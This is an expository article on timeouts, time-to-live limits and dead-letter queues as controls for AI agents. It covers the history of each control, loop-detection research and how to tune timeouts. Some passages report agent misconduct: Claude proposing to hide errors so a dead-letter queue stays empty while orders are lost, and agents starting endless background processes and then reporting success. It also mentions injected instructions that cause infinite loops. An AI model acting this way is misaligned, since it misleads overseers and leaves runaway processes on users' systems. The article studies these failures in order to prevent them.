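# Timeouts, time-to-live limits and dead-letter queues as safety controls between AI agents

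## What timeouts, time-to-live limits and dead-letter queues are, and where they came from

Timeouts, time-to-live limits and dead-letter queues are controls that keep one program from waiting forever for another. Engineers developed them for computer networks and for software that carries messages between business applications. Developers now apply them to AI agents that hand work to one another, because an agent may hang, loop or answer too late.

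Suppose a company uses AI agents to check invoices. An agent here is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent, to carry out a task. The orchestrator is the agent or ordinary program that assigns tasks to the others and collects their results. At 10:00, the orchestrator sends a second agent a message, which is a block of data passed from one program to another. The message contains a task, meaning a piece of work with a result to return. In this case, the task is to compare an invoice with the purchase order and report any difference. By 10:20, the orchestrator has received no reply. The second agent may have crashed, or it may be waiting for a third agent, repeating a search that fails every time, or one minute from finishing. The orchestrator cannot distinguish between these cases from the lack of a reply alone.

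A timeout would have ended the wait at a point fixed in advance, say 10:10. With a hard timeout, something outside the second agent ends the wait or the run whatever the agent does. If the orchestrator only writes "answer within ten minutes" into the task and relies on the agent to comply, the limit is a soft deadline. A time-to-live limit, or TTL, determines when a message, a task or a task's record expires. It can count time (the task lapses at 11:00), storage (the system deletes the saved result after a day) or hops, meaning the number of times agents may pass the task on, so a TTL always needs its unit. A TTL that counts hops is a hop limit.

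A dead-letter queue is a separate store for messages or tasks that expired or failed too often. Each item, called a dead letter, stays there for inspection, another attempt or a person's decision about what to do with it. With all three controls in place, the orchestrator stops waiting at 10:10, tries the invoice twice more, moves it to the dead-letter queue and continues with the next invoice. A clerk finds the failed invoice in the queue that afternoon.

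### Slow or dead

All three controls deal with the same difficulty, which is that silence over a network is ambiguous. In the classic treatment, *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) studied programs, or processes, that exchange messages and have to agree on a single value, 0 or 1. Their practical example was a database spread over several machines, which must either all record a transaction or all discard it. They assumed nothing about how fast a process runs or how long a message takes, and the processes had no synchronized clocks and no way to detect that another process had stopped. Under those conditions, one process cannot tell whether another has stopped or is only running very slowly. They proved that no protocol can then guarantee a decision if even one process may stop without notice, even when the network delivers every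 message correctly and exactly once.

The proof relies on the fact that a silent process may be either dead or slow. It assumes that a protocol can tolerate one stopped process, and that the group is in a state from which it could still decide either 0 or 1. It also assumes that the outcome depends on what one process, p, does next: if p takes a certain step now, the group decides 0, and if p takes another step first, the group decides 1. The other processes must be able to decide without p, because p may be dead. But if p is only slow, its steps can arrive after the others have decided and still lead to either value, which contradicts the decision already made. If the two steps belong to different processes, their order doesn't affect the result, so the assumption fails in that case too. An unlucky series of delays can therefore always postpone the decision indefinitely.

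An orchestrator that waits for an invoice check is not trying to reach consensus, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but the premise about slow and dead partners does. Fischer and colleagues also noted that every commit protocol of the kind they studied has a "window of vulnerability", an interval in which one delayed or unreachable process can make the whole algorithm wait indefinitely. This is much like the orchestrator's situation at 10:20. They did not regard the problem as hopeless in practice, and called for models with realistic assumptions about timing. A timeout is one such assumption, for instance that a partner that has sent nothing for ten minutes is dead. This is a guess unless the longest possible delivery and processing times are known. *Efficient Algorithms to Implement Unreliable Failure Detectors* states that timeouts derived from such bounds detect failures reliably.

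Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out what programs can do with guesses about which processes have crashed. Each process has a failure detector, which keeps a list of the processes it "suspects" have crashed. The list may be wrong, and the detector may correct it later. They described detectors by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every process that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects a process that is still running.

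These properties correspond to the two ways a timeout can be wrong. If it is too long, the orchestrator keeps waiting for an agent that died at 10:01. If it is too short, it causes a premature stop, ending a run that would have finished. Any finite timeout gives completeness, since a dead partner sends nothing and the clock eventually runs out, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Chandra and Toueg pointed out that a detector that permanently suspects every process makes at most n(n − 1) mistakes among n processes, but is useless because it provides no information. A timeout of zero seconds would have the same defect.

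They also sketched an implementation. Every process regularly sends the others a message to show that it is alive. If process p receives none from q within the timeout, it adds q to its list of suspects. If a message from q arrives later, p removes q from the list and lengthens the timeout for q to make the same mistake less likely. In many practical systems the timeout eventually becomes long enough to prevent such mistakes, but in a system with no limit on delays, premature timeouts can keep happening forever.

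The harm from wrongly suspecting that a process has crashed depends on what the system does next. In Chandra and Toueg's approach, a timeout only raises a suspicion. The suspected process keeps taking part and the others still accept its messages, so the worst result is delay. They contrasted this with Isis, a toolkit for fault-tolerant programs, which removes a suspected process from all its groups and so in effect forces it to crash. With each mistake Isis loses a working process, and too many mistakes can shut the system down. Its timeouts therefore had to be near the worst-case delay, and were more than ten seconds in the version used at the time, while Chandra and Toueg could set theirs closer to the average. The orchestrator has the same choice at 10:10. It can stop waiting but still accept a late answer, or it can have the run killed, which calls for a longer timeout.

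### Time to live: from seconds to hops

The time-to-live limit comes from the Internet Protocol, the rules by which computers pass packets of data from network to network. An August 1979 draft, *Internet Protocol* (RFC Editor, 1979), already includes a time-to-live field. The version that became the standard, *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981), describes the field as a "self destruct time limit". The sender writes a number into the packet, each machine along the route reduces it, and the machine at which it reaches zero destroys the packet. According to Postel, this is meant to get rid of undeliverable packets and to limit how long any packet can exist.

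The time-to-live field was measured in seconds, and its eight bits allowed a maximum of 255, a little over four minutes. But Postel also required every machine that handles a packet to subtract at least one, even if it took less than a second. Machines soon handled packets much faster than that, so the field came to count machines instead of seconds. If a packet starts with a value of 5 and enters a loop between two misconfigured routers, the router that makes the fifth subtraction discards it, however little time has passed.

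In *Requirements for IP Version 4 Routers*, Baker (1995) wrote that the time-to-live field served "somewhat schizophrenically" as both a hop limit and a time limit. Baker considered the hop limit critical because it prevents routing faults from filling the network with packets that circle endlessly. Protocols such as TCP, which reassembles a stream of data from packets, relied on the time limit to keep very old packets from corrupting later exchanges. Router makers argued that the time limit was difficult to implement and that nobody had documented any harm from leaving it out. Baker reluctantly made it optional, but noted that rare faults which are hard to reproduce would leave few documented cases anyway.

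The next version of the protocol, IPv6, renamed the time-to-live field Hop Limit. Deering and Hinden (2017) explain in *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* that the name changed because IPv6 does not require machines to enforce a maximum packet lifetime, and that very few IPv4 implementations, if any, had ever done so. A protocol that needs protection from obsolete packets therefore has to provide its own.

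A hop limit and an age limit protect agents against different failures, so a designer who wants both protections has to set both limits. A hop limit of three stops two agents from passing an invoice back and forth all night, but it doesn't stop an agent from accepting the invoice on Monday and acting on it on Thursday, after the supplier has withdrawn it.

Baker's text also says that a router that discards an expired packet must normally notify the source with a "Time Exceeded" message. Operators may turn these messages off, but they must be on by default. The diagnostic tool traceroute uses them to work out the path that packets take. If an agent system lets tasks expire without such a notice, the orchestrator gets no reply and cannot tell why, as happened at 10:20.

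### Dead letters

A sender can usually resend a lost packet, but losing a message that contains an order or a payment is more serious. The software that carries such messages, called a message broker, therefore needs somewhere to put the ones it cannot deliver. This place is called a dead-letter queue, after the postal term for a letter that can be neither delivered nor returned. Hohpe and Woolf (2003) included this existing idea among the 65 messaging designs in *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, under the name Dead Letter Channel. Their entry traces "dead letter queue" to literature on MQSeries, IBM's broker, and gives "dead message queue" as another name.

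In the dead-letter channel pattern, a messaging system moves a message that it cannot or should not deliver to a special channel. Each machine typically has its own channel, so the move does not depend on the network, which may be what failed. The channel's location also shows which machine the message was on, and the system may record the channel the message was meant for. The entry lists a related pattern, Message Expiration, in which the sender sets a time after which nobody should process the message. A broker can move expired messages to the dead-letter channel, so a message that exceeds its time-to-live limit can end up in a dead-letter queue.

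Amazon's Simple Queue Service combines the queue with a timeout and a counter. When a worker fetches a message, the service leaves it in the queue but hides it from other workers for a set period called the visibility timeout. This is a simple kind of lease, a claim that lapses unless its holder renews it. A worker that finishes the job deletes the message. If the worker crashes first, the period runs out, the message becomes visible again, and the service adds one to its receive count. Once the count reaches a configured limit, the service moves the message to the dead-letter queue. This catches poison tasks, which fail on every attempt because of their own content, such as an invoice file that crashes every program that opens it. It also catches tasks that take longer than the visibility timeout, because the count rises whether the worker has crashed or is just slow.

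The early catalogue on the Enterprise Integration Patterns website lists an Invalid Message Channel, for messages that arrive but make no sense to the receiver, and a separate Dead Letter Channel, for messages that the system cannot deliver. Later practice has blurred this distinction. Most failed agent tasks fit neither description very well, because the task arrived and the agent could read it, but the work went wrong. Agent systems need the broader sense of "dead letter", which covers any task that has used up its attempts.

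Operators also have to turn on a dead-letter queue. In Kafka Connect, a tool that moves data in and out of the Kafka messaging system, connectors that export data use the queue only if the operator configures them to tolerate errors. Otherwise the connector aborts when it hits an error, and no message reaches the queue.

### Deadlines in early agent systems

Researchers were writing time limits into messages between cooperating programs before the Internet Protocol became a standard. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network in which a node with a task to hand out, called the manager, announces it to the other nodes. Nodes that could do the work send bids, and the manager awards the contract to one or more of them. Every announcement has an expiration time. In Smith's example, from a simulated sensor network that maps vehicle traffic, node 25 asks for sensor data from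 one area and sets a limit of 17:30 on 28 February 1979. *Contract Net Code and Sample Output Interlisp Dec 1978* contains an earlier announcement function, dated October 1978, that already fills in an expiration time.

This limit applies only to the bidding, not to when the work must be finished. Smith thought little depended on it, because late bids are "not catastrophic": at worst the manager picks a less suitable contractor. A manager may also award the contract early if a satisfactory bid arrives. Smith assumed that all nodes share a synchronized clock, an assumption that Fischer and colleagues removed a few years later. A contractor in this scheme may divide its task and hire further contractors, acting as their manager. The design therefore allowed chains of delegation from the start, but none of the four main slots in an announcement is for recording the length of the chain.

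Two decades later the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined a common format for messages between agents. Its *FIPA ACL Message Structure Specification* became a standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002). One field, reply-by, sets a deadline for the answer. The lecture slides *Agent Communication* define it as the latest time by which the sending agent would like to have received a reply, and the lecture notes *ACL & Protocols* call it "a guideline". An earlier version of FIPA's text makes only the performative mandatory, which names the type of message (a request, for instance), so the deadline was optional as well as soft. Setting reply-by does not stop anything by itself, whereas a router destroys an expired packet whether or not the sender or receiver cooperates.

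### What changes with a language model

Most of this engineering assumes that tasks of the same type take a fairly predictable amount of time. Operators can measure how long a database query or a packet transfer usually takes. A language-model agent decides during the run how many steps to take, which tools to call and whether to ask another agent, so the same type of task may take seconds one time and an hour the next. Chandra and Toueg had already observed that variable workloads make timing assumptions "at best, probabilistic". Agents' run times vary more, so a wider range of timeouts can look defensible.

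Output is also a less reliable sign that an agent is working properly. A crashed process sends nothing, but an agent stuck in a loop keeps producing output. An idle timeout measures the time since the last sign of progress instead of the total duration, so it will not catch such an agent if every new line of text counts as progress.

Developers usually run language models with some randomness in the choice of words, so two runs on the same input can take different paths. A task may fail three times and succeed on the fourth attempt with nothing repaired, which makes a poison task harder to recognise. Dead letters are also harder to diagnose, because a replay may not reproduce the failure even with a complete record of the first run. A developer's post, *Dead-letter queues are the ultimate agentic feedback loop* (2026), sensibly recommends saving the full prompt, the parameters of each tool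 call and the error response with every failed action.

Agents also act on the world while they work. A router can discard a packet and have nothing to undo, but an agent stopped at 10:10 may already have emailed the supplier or approved half of a payment, and a second attempt may repeat those actions. The developer's post says that if retries duplicate side effects, the team should fix that before building anything on its dead-letter queue.

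The last difference is the most serious for safety. Fischer and colleagues studied processes that stop, and set aside the worse kind, which keep running and send wrong messages. A language-model agent often fails in that worse way, giving a fluent, punctual and incorrect answer that no timeout catches. The developer's post describes giving Claude, Anthropic's language model, access to a messaging system's error logs and code and asking it to investigate 47 dead letters. Claude traced them to three causes, opened a report on each and submitted a repair for the simplest. However, it had first proposed wrapping the failing code so that errors no longer surfaced, which would have kept the dead-letter queue empty while the system lost orders. The submitted repair addressed a missing check for empty values, but the first proposal had also included extra checks of that kind, so a reviewer could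 not have told the two apart by the type of edit. This is one person's account of one trial and does not show how often such things happen, but it does show that an empty dead-letter queue is weak evidence that the work is going well.

### What the limits bound

Each control caps a quantity that a program can count without understanding the task. The controls are therefore dependable and need few resources, but they also miss many problems.

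| Control | What it caps | What can still happen within the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | Length of a wait or a run | The agent returns a wrong answer on time |
| Time-to-live in time | Age of a message or task | The agent acts on facts that changed a minute ago |
| Hop limit | Number of times agents pass a task on | One agent holds the task for days, or splits it into many |
| Attempt limit with a dead-letter queue | Number of failed tries | Each try repeats the same payment |

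The splitting in the third row quickly multiplies the number of tasks. If every agent divides its task into five and the hop limit is four, a single request can produce 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 further tasks, all within the limit.

In distributed-systems theory, liveness means that a system eventually makes progress, and safety means that it never does anything forbidden. Timeouts are tools for liveness. Chandra and Toueg wrote that a premature timeout can delay an application but cannot make it unsafe. They could say this because they had proved that their algorithms never reach a forbidden state, however badly the failure detector performs. Nobody has such a proof for an agent that reads invoices and moves money. A time limit does reduce the harm from a runaway agent, because it limits how long the agent can do damage. But an agent that pays the wrong supplier forty seconds after it receives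 the task, on the first attempt and without passing the task on, stays within all of these limits.

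## Finding where agents can stall or run without end

A limit protects only the wait or loop it applies to. The first step is therefore to list every place where an agent waits for another agent, a tool or a person, or can send work back to an agent that has already handled it. Each entry includes what the agent is waiting for, what would normally end the wait, and which limit applies if that never happens. If no limit applies, the path is unbounded.

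The simplest way for an agent to stall indefinitely is a silent hang. The agent that checks invoices requests a document from a supplier's website, the site accepts the connection but never responds, and the agent waits for as long as its program runs.

A circular wait involves at least two parties. For example, the checking agent asks a purchasing agent to confirm an order number, and the purchasing agent asks for the invoice date before it will answer. If each handles one request at a time, both wait forever although neither has crashed. People can also cause a circular wait, as when two approvers each wait for the other to sign first. A reviewer can find circular waits by drawing an arrow from each party to whatever it waits for and checking whether any path of arrows leads back to its starting point.

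In an unbounded retry, the same step fails and starts again indefinitely. For example, a program might ask a model for the total on an invoice in a fixed format, fail to read the reply and ask again. If something in the invoice makes the model break the format every time, the requests never end.

Two agents can also keep answering each other. The purchasing agent and the checking agent both have instructions to reply to every message, so when the checking agent sends a thank-you, each reply prompts another. Both respond promptly and every message is new, so an idle timeout may never expire.

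A background job with no end condition is the easiest kind to overlook. For example, a clerk asks an agent to watch for a late invoice. The agent starts a separate script that checks the mailbox every minute, then reports that monitoring is in place and finishes. The agent's run takes a few seconds, well within any timeout, but the script is still checking the mailbox a month after the invoice arrives.

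### Whether a limit covers the loop

Many loops are hard to find by reading code because no single line contains them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes IAL-Scan, a tool that searches a program's source code for them without running the program. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a path that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit.

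Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, offer limits. LangChain can cap the number of iterations, and OpenAI's Agents SDK can cap an agent's turns. But developers sometimes leave these limits out, disable them or attach them to the wrong part of the program. IAL-Scan therefore checks bound coverage, meaning whether a limit applies to the path that repeats.

Hou and colleagues give the example of an agent with a turn limit inside a larger loop run by an evaluator. Suppose the agent drafts a payment report in at most ten turns, and the evaluator sends back every report it finds unsatisfactory. Each rejection starts a new drafting run and resets the turn count, so after 500 rejections the system may have used 5,000 turns even though no run exceeded ten. Limiting the outer loop to three runs would cap the agent at 30 turns in total. Nested limits multiply, so if each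 turn makes one tool call with up to five attempts, the worst case is 150 attempts.

IAL-Scan looks for such gaps in four steps. Hou and colleagues illustrate them with code from bisheng, an open-source project. The code sends a conversation to a model. If the model requests a web search, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again.

The tool first translates the source code into a description that does not depend on the framework. The description records what controls each loop, which calls go to models, tools or agents, what saved data grows, and which exits and limits exist. The translation must also capture connections that the framework makes. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer can link two workflow steps so that one triggers the other without a direct call in the code.

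IAL-Scan then turns the description into a graph whose points are loops, costly calls and growing data. Arrows show which point can lead to which. Some arrows represent a retry after an error, or an agent calling itself again through a tool. In bisheng, the arrows run from the loop to the model call, then to the growing conversation and back to the loop.

The third step finds strongly connected components, which are groups of points where every point can be reached from every other. Execution can loop through such a group repeatedly. IAL-Scan ignores exits in this search because execution may never take them. It keeps a group if an agent can enter it and the repetition involves agent actions, costly calls or growing data.

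Finally, the tool identifies what determines whether the loop runs again and checks whether a limit applies. The bisheng loop exits when the model stops requesting searches, but IAL-Scan does not count this as a limit because the model's output controls it. The code also contains a "break" command that a reader could easily mistake for a way out of the loop, but it ends only an inner loop over the individual tool requests.

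Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, reduced these to 74 findings, and human reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In the other six cases, a limit existed but the tool missed it, for example because the limit was a counter outside the loop or a framework default.

| What repeats without an effective limit | Confirmed cases | Share | Projects |
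| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retry after a failure | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Chat between several agents | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| Steps of a workflow | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Agent runs, delegation or evaluator feedback | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

Retries produced the most cases, but unlimited chat between agents affected the most projects. One retry loop was in LiteRAG, where a planning program keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one it can read and accept. The program discards errors from reading the plans without reporting them, so a run of malformed plans would look from outside like ordinary waiting. Another retry loop was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA published. If the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, with no limit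 on attempts.

An outsider can set off a loop of this kind without access to the code. In the threat model that Hou and colleagues use, an attacker can only send ordinary input, such as a document or a support ticket, but that can be enough if the input makes the same step fail every time. They list exhausted budgets for model calls and a blocked model service as possible effects in 65 of the 68 cases.

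The reviewers confirmed these cases by reading code, so a confirmed case is a loop that no strong limit would stop, but it may never have run away in practice. The rate of 47 projects in 6,549 (about 0.7%) is a lower bound on how common unbounded paths are. IAL-Scan searches for cycles, so it misses a single call that never returns. It covers only Python and eight frameworks, and leaves out loops in which the lack of progress depends on the meaning of what agents write. It also treats a path as covered if the limit depends on a configuration setting, which an operator may later change.

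Hou and colleagues looked for missed cases only in the 264 projects that contained candidates, using a coding agent and, separately, a language model that read the files one by one. These two methods flagged 239 further places in the code, and reviewers confirmed seven of them as loops that IAL-Scan had missed. The seven included workflow cycles in LangGraph, tool loops that developers had written by hand, and conversations without an effective turn limit. Missing seven loops while finding 68 is a good result, but it doesn't show how many IAL-Scan missed in the other 6,285 projects.

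For someone checking a single system, the unfiltered list may be more useful than the filtered one, because filtering can drop real cases. When Hou and colleagues ran the filter three times on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases. Projects with candidates averaged only 1.3 each, few enough for a person to read in full. A general coding agent is a weaker substitute. The one in the comparison found 50 of the 68 cases and reached its three-minute time limit or an error limit in 75 of the 264 projects.

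### Loops that agents create while they run

An agent that can run commands or schedule jobs can create an unbounded path that was not in the code before it started. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) reports this from a two-week study of six agents on a Discord chat server. The agents had email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers tested them, some with ordinary requests and others with attacks.

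The looping experiment began with a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took one down. But every few messages, a user had been prompting them to write more. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop deliberately, using two agents, Ash and Flux, both running on the language model Kimi K2.5.

In the first of four attempts, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. In the second, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to watch that same file for signs that it was out of date, so each check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with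 ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

The third attempt was an open conversation between the agents. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for messages from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two copies. It cleared up the confusion after about six minutes and ended the exchange.

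In the fourth attempt, the researcher told each agent to answer every message from the other with its thoughts and a further question. *Agents of Chaos* first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text used to measure model use. The paper's web version corrects the duration to about one hour, after which the agents themselves ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. The project's *Suggestions* page lists further proposed corrections, found by checking the paper against the logs.

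The correction makes the conversation much weaker evidence of a runaway loop. No outside limit stopped the agents, but none was needed. The background jobs are the stronger finding. Besides the two scripts from the second attempt, Flux set up a scheduled job during the fourth attempt to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. In each case, the agent responded to a brief request by starting a permanent process on its owner's server, then reported success and moved on.

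The inventory should therefore include everything an agent can start, as well as everything it waits for. A simple check is to list the running processes and scheduled jobs before and after a test task, then find out what will end each new one. Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Agents of Chaos* cites earlier research in which instructions hidden in an agent's input caused infinite loops of actions with a success rate above 80%.

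Some loops can be detected only by monitoring the agent's actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a fixed cap on steps, such as 50 per task, and two checks for loops. The first check converts each tool call and its inputs into a short code, called a hash, which is the same for identical calls. It reports a loop if the same hash occurs twice at most W steps apart. With W = 5, an agent that searches for the same invoice number at steps 12 and 16 triggers the check. The second check triggers if the agent's state has not changed for a set number of steps.

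Agents can easily evade both checks by accident. An agent that changes one word in every search produces a new hash each time, and the messages between Ash and Flux changed the state of the conversation at every step. The formula can also be too strict because it reports a loop at the first repetition. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that carry out investigations, found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones with the model Gemini-3-Flash. A monitor that stopped every run at the first repeated step would have ended most of the successful ones. Unlike the formula, the guide's text suggests breaking the loop only after the same call has appeared a chosen number of times. The step cap is cruder, but it stops a run even if every action looks new.

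### How often agents stall or loop

Researchers have counted failures in multi-agent systems since 2025, though they have counted different things. The best-known early study is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), its first version covered 150 tasks in five frameworks, and expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure, including unnecessary repetition. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a later version covered more than 1,600 annotated runs in seven frameworks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* uses the same list of failures and gives rates of 15.7% for repeating steps, 12.4% for not recognising when a task is complete, and 6.2% for stopping too early.

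In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed problem reports from 21 open-source projects and found 944 that concerned several agents working together. The largest category, at 22.0%, was agent coordination and execution, which includes infinite loops, runs that continue after they should have ended, and systems that hang because agents compete for a resource.

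One user in that study reported that tasks repeated in a loop, so the step that should have combined their results never ran. Another found that ending the receiving agent did not end the program. However, the most common types in the category were faulty handovers between agents (62 reports) and steps in the wrong order (40). Infinite loops were one of eight other types that together account for roughly 106 reports. Developers usually report what they notice and can describe, so these figures probably understate silent hangs.

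Other studies suggest that most multi-agent failures involve neither stalling nor looping. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs, each of which could have several faults. In 62.1% of them, agents kept to a wrong view of the problem after a correction, and in 59.6% they agreed too soon. A shorter time limit would not help with either fault, and could make premature agreement worse. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, classed 75.17% of the failures it recorded as silent errors, in which the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without signalling an error.

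Surveys of companies give much higher figures for runaway agents. Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, surveyed 250 senior managers responsible for technology spending at large firms in the United States, Britain and India. Of these, 97% said that an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36% said that such sessions had materially affected budgets or operations. Cognizant has a commercial interest in the result, since its article on the survey promotes a product for controlling AI costs. The question could also cover a long job that worked properly but cost more than planned. The survey's figures on safeguards are more relevant to an inventory. Only 32% of the organisations had automatic breakers for loops and retries, the least common safeguard in the survey, and 46% had defined, for most of their workflows, a point at which a person steps in.

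## Choosing how long to wait

Each place where an agent can stall needs a time limit, and the right length depends on what the limit covers. Ten minutes is generous for one web request, but it may be too short for a whole invoice check that includes several retries.

### Which clock to set

Temporal is a system that runs long jobs and resumes them after crashes, and its settings clearly illustrate the time limits that agent systems need. In Temporal, an activity is a piece of work that interacts with the outside world, such as having an agent check an invoice, and a worker is the program that carries it out. If one attempt at an activity fails, Temporal can start another.

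Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* describes four timeouts. The start-to-close timeout limits a single attempt and restarts with each retry. The schedule-to-close timeout limits the whole activity, including all retries and time in the queue, while the schedule-to-start timeout limits only the time in the queue. The heartbeat timeout is an idle timeout that limits the gap between heartbeats, the messages a worker sends to report that it is still making progress. A limit on a single call, such as a request to a website, belongs in the activity's own code, and Temporal recommends making it shorter than the start-to-close timeout.

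| What the clock measures | Temporal's setting | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One call to a model, tool or website | Set in the activity's code | A website that accepts a connection and never replies | An agent that makes a thousand quick calls |
| One attempt | Start-to-close | A crashed, hung or looping run | Endless retries, each within the limit |
| The whole task with all its attempts | Schedule-to-close | Endless retries | An early hang, until the full allowance has run out |
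| Time since the last sign of progress | Heartbeat | A silent hang or crash, soon after it happens | A looping agent that keeps producing output |
| Time in the queue | Schedule-to-start | A shortage of workers | Anything that goes wrong after work begins |

*Timers, Timeouts, and the Art of Waiting in Temporal* (Egger and Smith, 2026) gives the example of a two-hour activity that hangs after five minutes. If the only timeout is a limit on how long the attempt can run, nobody finds out for nearly two hours. A 30-second heartbeat timeout reveals the problem in that time.

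The usefulness of a heartbeat depends on what triggers it. Temporal recommends heartbeats for work that can report definite progress, such as reading a large file. An agent has no obvious equivalent measure of progress. If the surrounding program sends a heartbeat after every reply from the model, a looping agent never triggers the heartbeat timeout. If the program sends heartbeats on a fixed schedule, they show only that the program is running. A looping agent therefore also needs a limit on the total time of each attempt. An idle timeout can also stop healthy work, for example when a model reasons for a minute without producing output.

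Temporal's default settings leave gaps. Temporal requires a time limit on either each attempt or the whole activity, but the heartbeat timeout is off unless a developer sets it. If the developer limits only the whole activity, Temporal applies the same limit to each attempt, so one hung attempt can use up all the time meant for retries. The documentation for Cadence, another workflow system, lists a similar fault, where the limit on one attempt equals the limit on the entire workflow. It recommends a meaningfully lower limit for the attempt and also flags long activities that have no heartbeat timeout.

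A further drawback of a limit on the entire workflow is that Temporal's server ends the workflow without notifying its code, so the code cannot clean up or alert anyone. Egger and Smith instead recommend a timer inside the workflow, so that the workflow's own code determines what happens when time runs out. An orchestrator might use a timeout to detect that the checking agent has hung, and a timer to write to the clerk if nobody has approved the invoice by 17:00.

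### The expected time to finish

To calculate how much time restarts save or waste, suppose the orchestrator stops any attempt that has not finished after t minutes and starts a new one, repeating this until an attempt finishes. Each attempt takes c minutes to set up. F(s) is the chance that an attempt finishes within s minutes of running, and E is the expected time until the task is done.

An attempt is still running after s minutes with probability 1 − F(s). Adding up these probabilities from 0 to t gives the average running time of an attempt, including those that the timeout cuts short. With probability F(t), the attempt finishes and the task is done. Otherwise the orchestrator is back where it started and needs another E minutes on average. This gives

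E = c + ∫₀ᵗ (1 − F(s)) ds + (1 − F(t)) × E

and solving for E gives

E = (c + ∫₀ᵗ (1 − F(s)) ds) / F(t).

Suppose that 20% of attempts hang forever and setup takes 2 minutes. The other 80% are healthy, with running times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes. This means that a healthy attempt is equally likely to finish in the next minute however long it has already run. Then F(t) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/10)), and the formula simplifies to

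E = 10 + (2 + 0.2t) / F(t).

The 10 is time spent in healthy attempts. The rest is setup time and time lost to hung attempts, which grows with the timeout.

| Timeout | Expected time to finish | Healthy attempts stopped | Healthy share of all stopped attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 minutes | 17.9 minutes | 30% | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 5% | 17% |
| 60 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 0.25% | 1% |

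The fastest setting is about 11.5 minutes, close to the 12 minutes in the table. But at 12 minutes, more than half of the attempts the orchestrator stops would have finished if left running. It stops about 43 such attempts for every 100 completed tasks, compared with about five at 30 minutes.

The formula counts only time, so it leaves out any harm from a premature stop beyond the delay. This is reasonable for an agent that only reads documents. If the agent also writes to suppliers, then after each stop a clerk may have to find out what it has already sent. Once the extra harm from a premature stop is equivalent to about seven minutes of delay, the 30-minute timeout is better overall than the 12-minute one. The 60-minute timeout becomes better than the 30-minute one only when that harm is equivalent to about 140 minutes. An operator who can roughly estimate the harm can therefore rule out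 many settings.

Restarting saves time only if an attempt that has already run for a while will probably take longer to finish than a new one. In the example, a long run is evidence of a hang. If no attempts hung, the expected time would be 12 minutes with no timeout and 12.9 minutes with a 12-minute timeout, because restarting would only repeat the setup. Restarting is even worse when running times are predictable. If every attempt takes exactly ten minutes, a nine-minute timeout prevents the task from ever finishing.

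In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman studied when to stop and restart a program that always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to repeat one fixed timeout. If it is unknown, a schedule of many short attempts and fewer long ones comes within a logarithmic factor of the best expected time. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) notes that this result does not guarantee that stopping runs early raises the chance of success when the total budget is limited.

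In the invoice example, timing out and retrying raises the chance of finishing. If the whole task has a limit of 60 minutes, including setup, a single attempt that may use all of it has about an 80% chance of finishing. A 30-minute timeout leaves time for most of a second attempt and raises the chance to 94%. A 12-minute timeout raises it to 97%. But if every healthy attempt needed 40 minutes, either timeout would reduce the chance to zero.

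### When attempts fail together

The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. Suppose 20% of invoices are poison tasks that hang every time. Restarts cannot complete them, and a shorter timeout only interrupts more of the healthy work on other invoices. The limit on attempts then matters as much as the timeout.

Coding agents appear to be closer to this second case. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and agent software. The outcome's dependence on the task ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that all attempts at a task end the same way.

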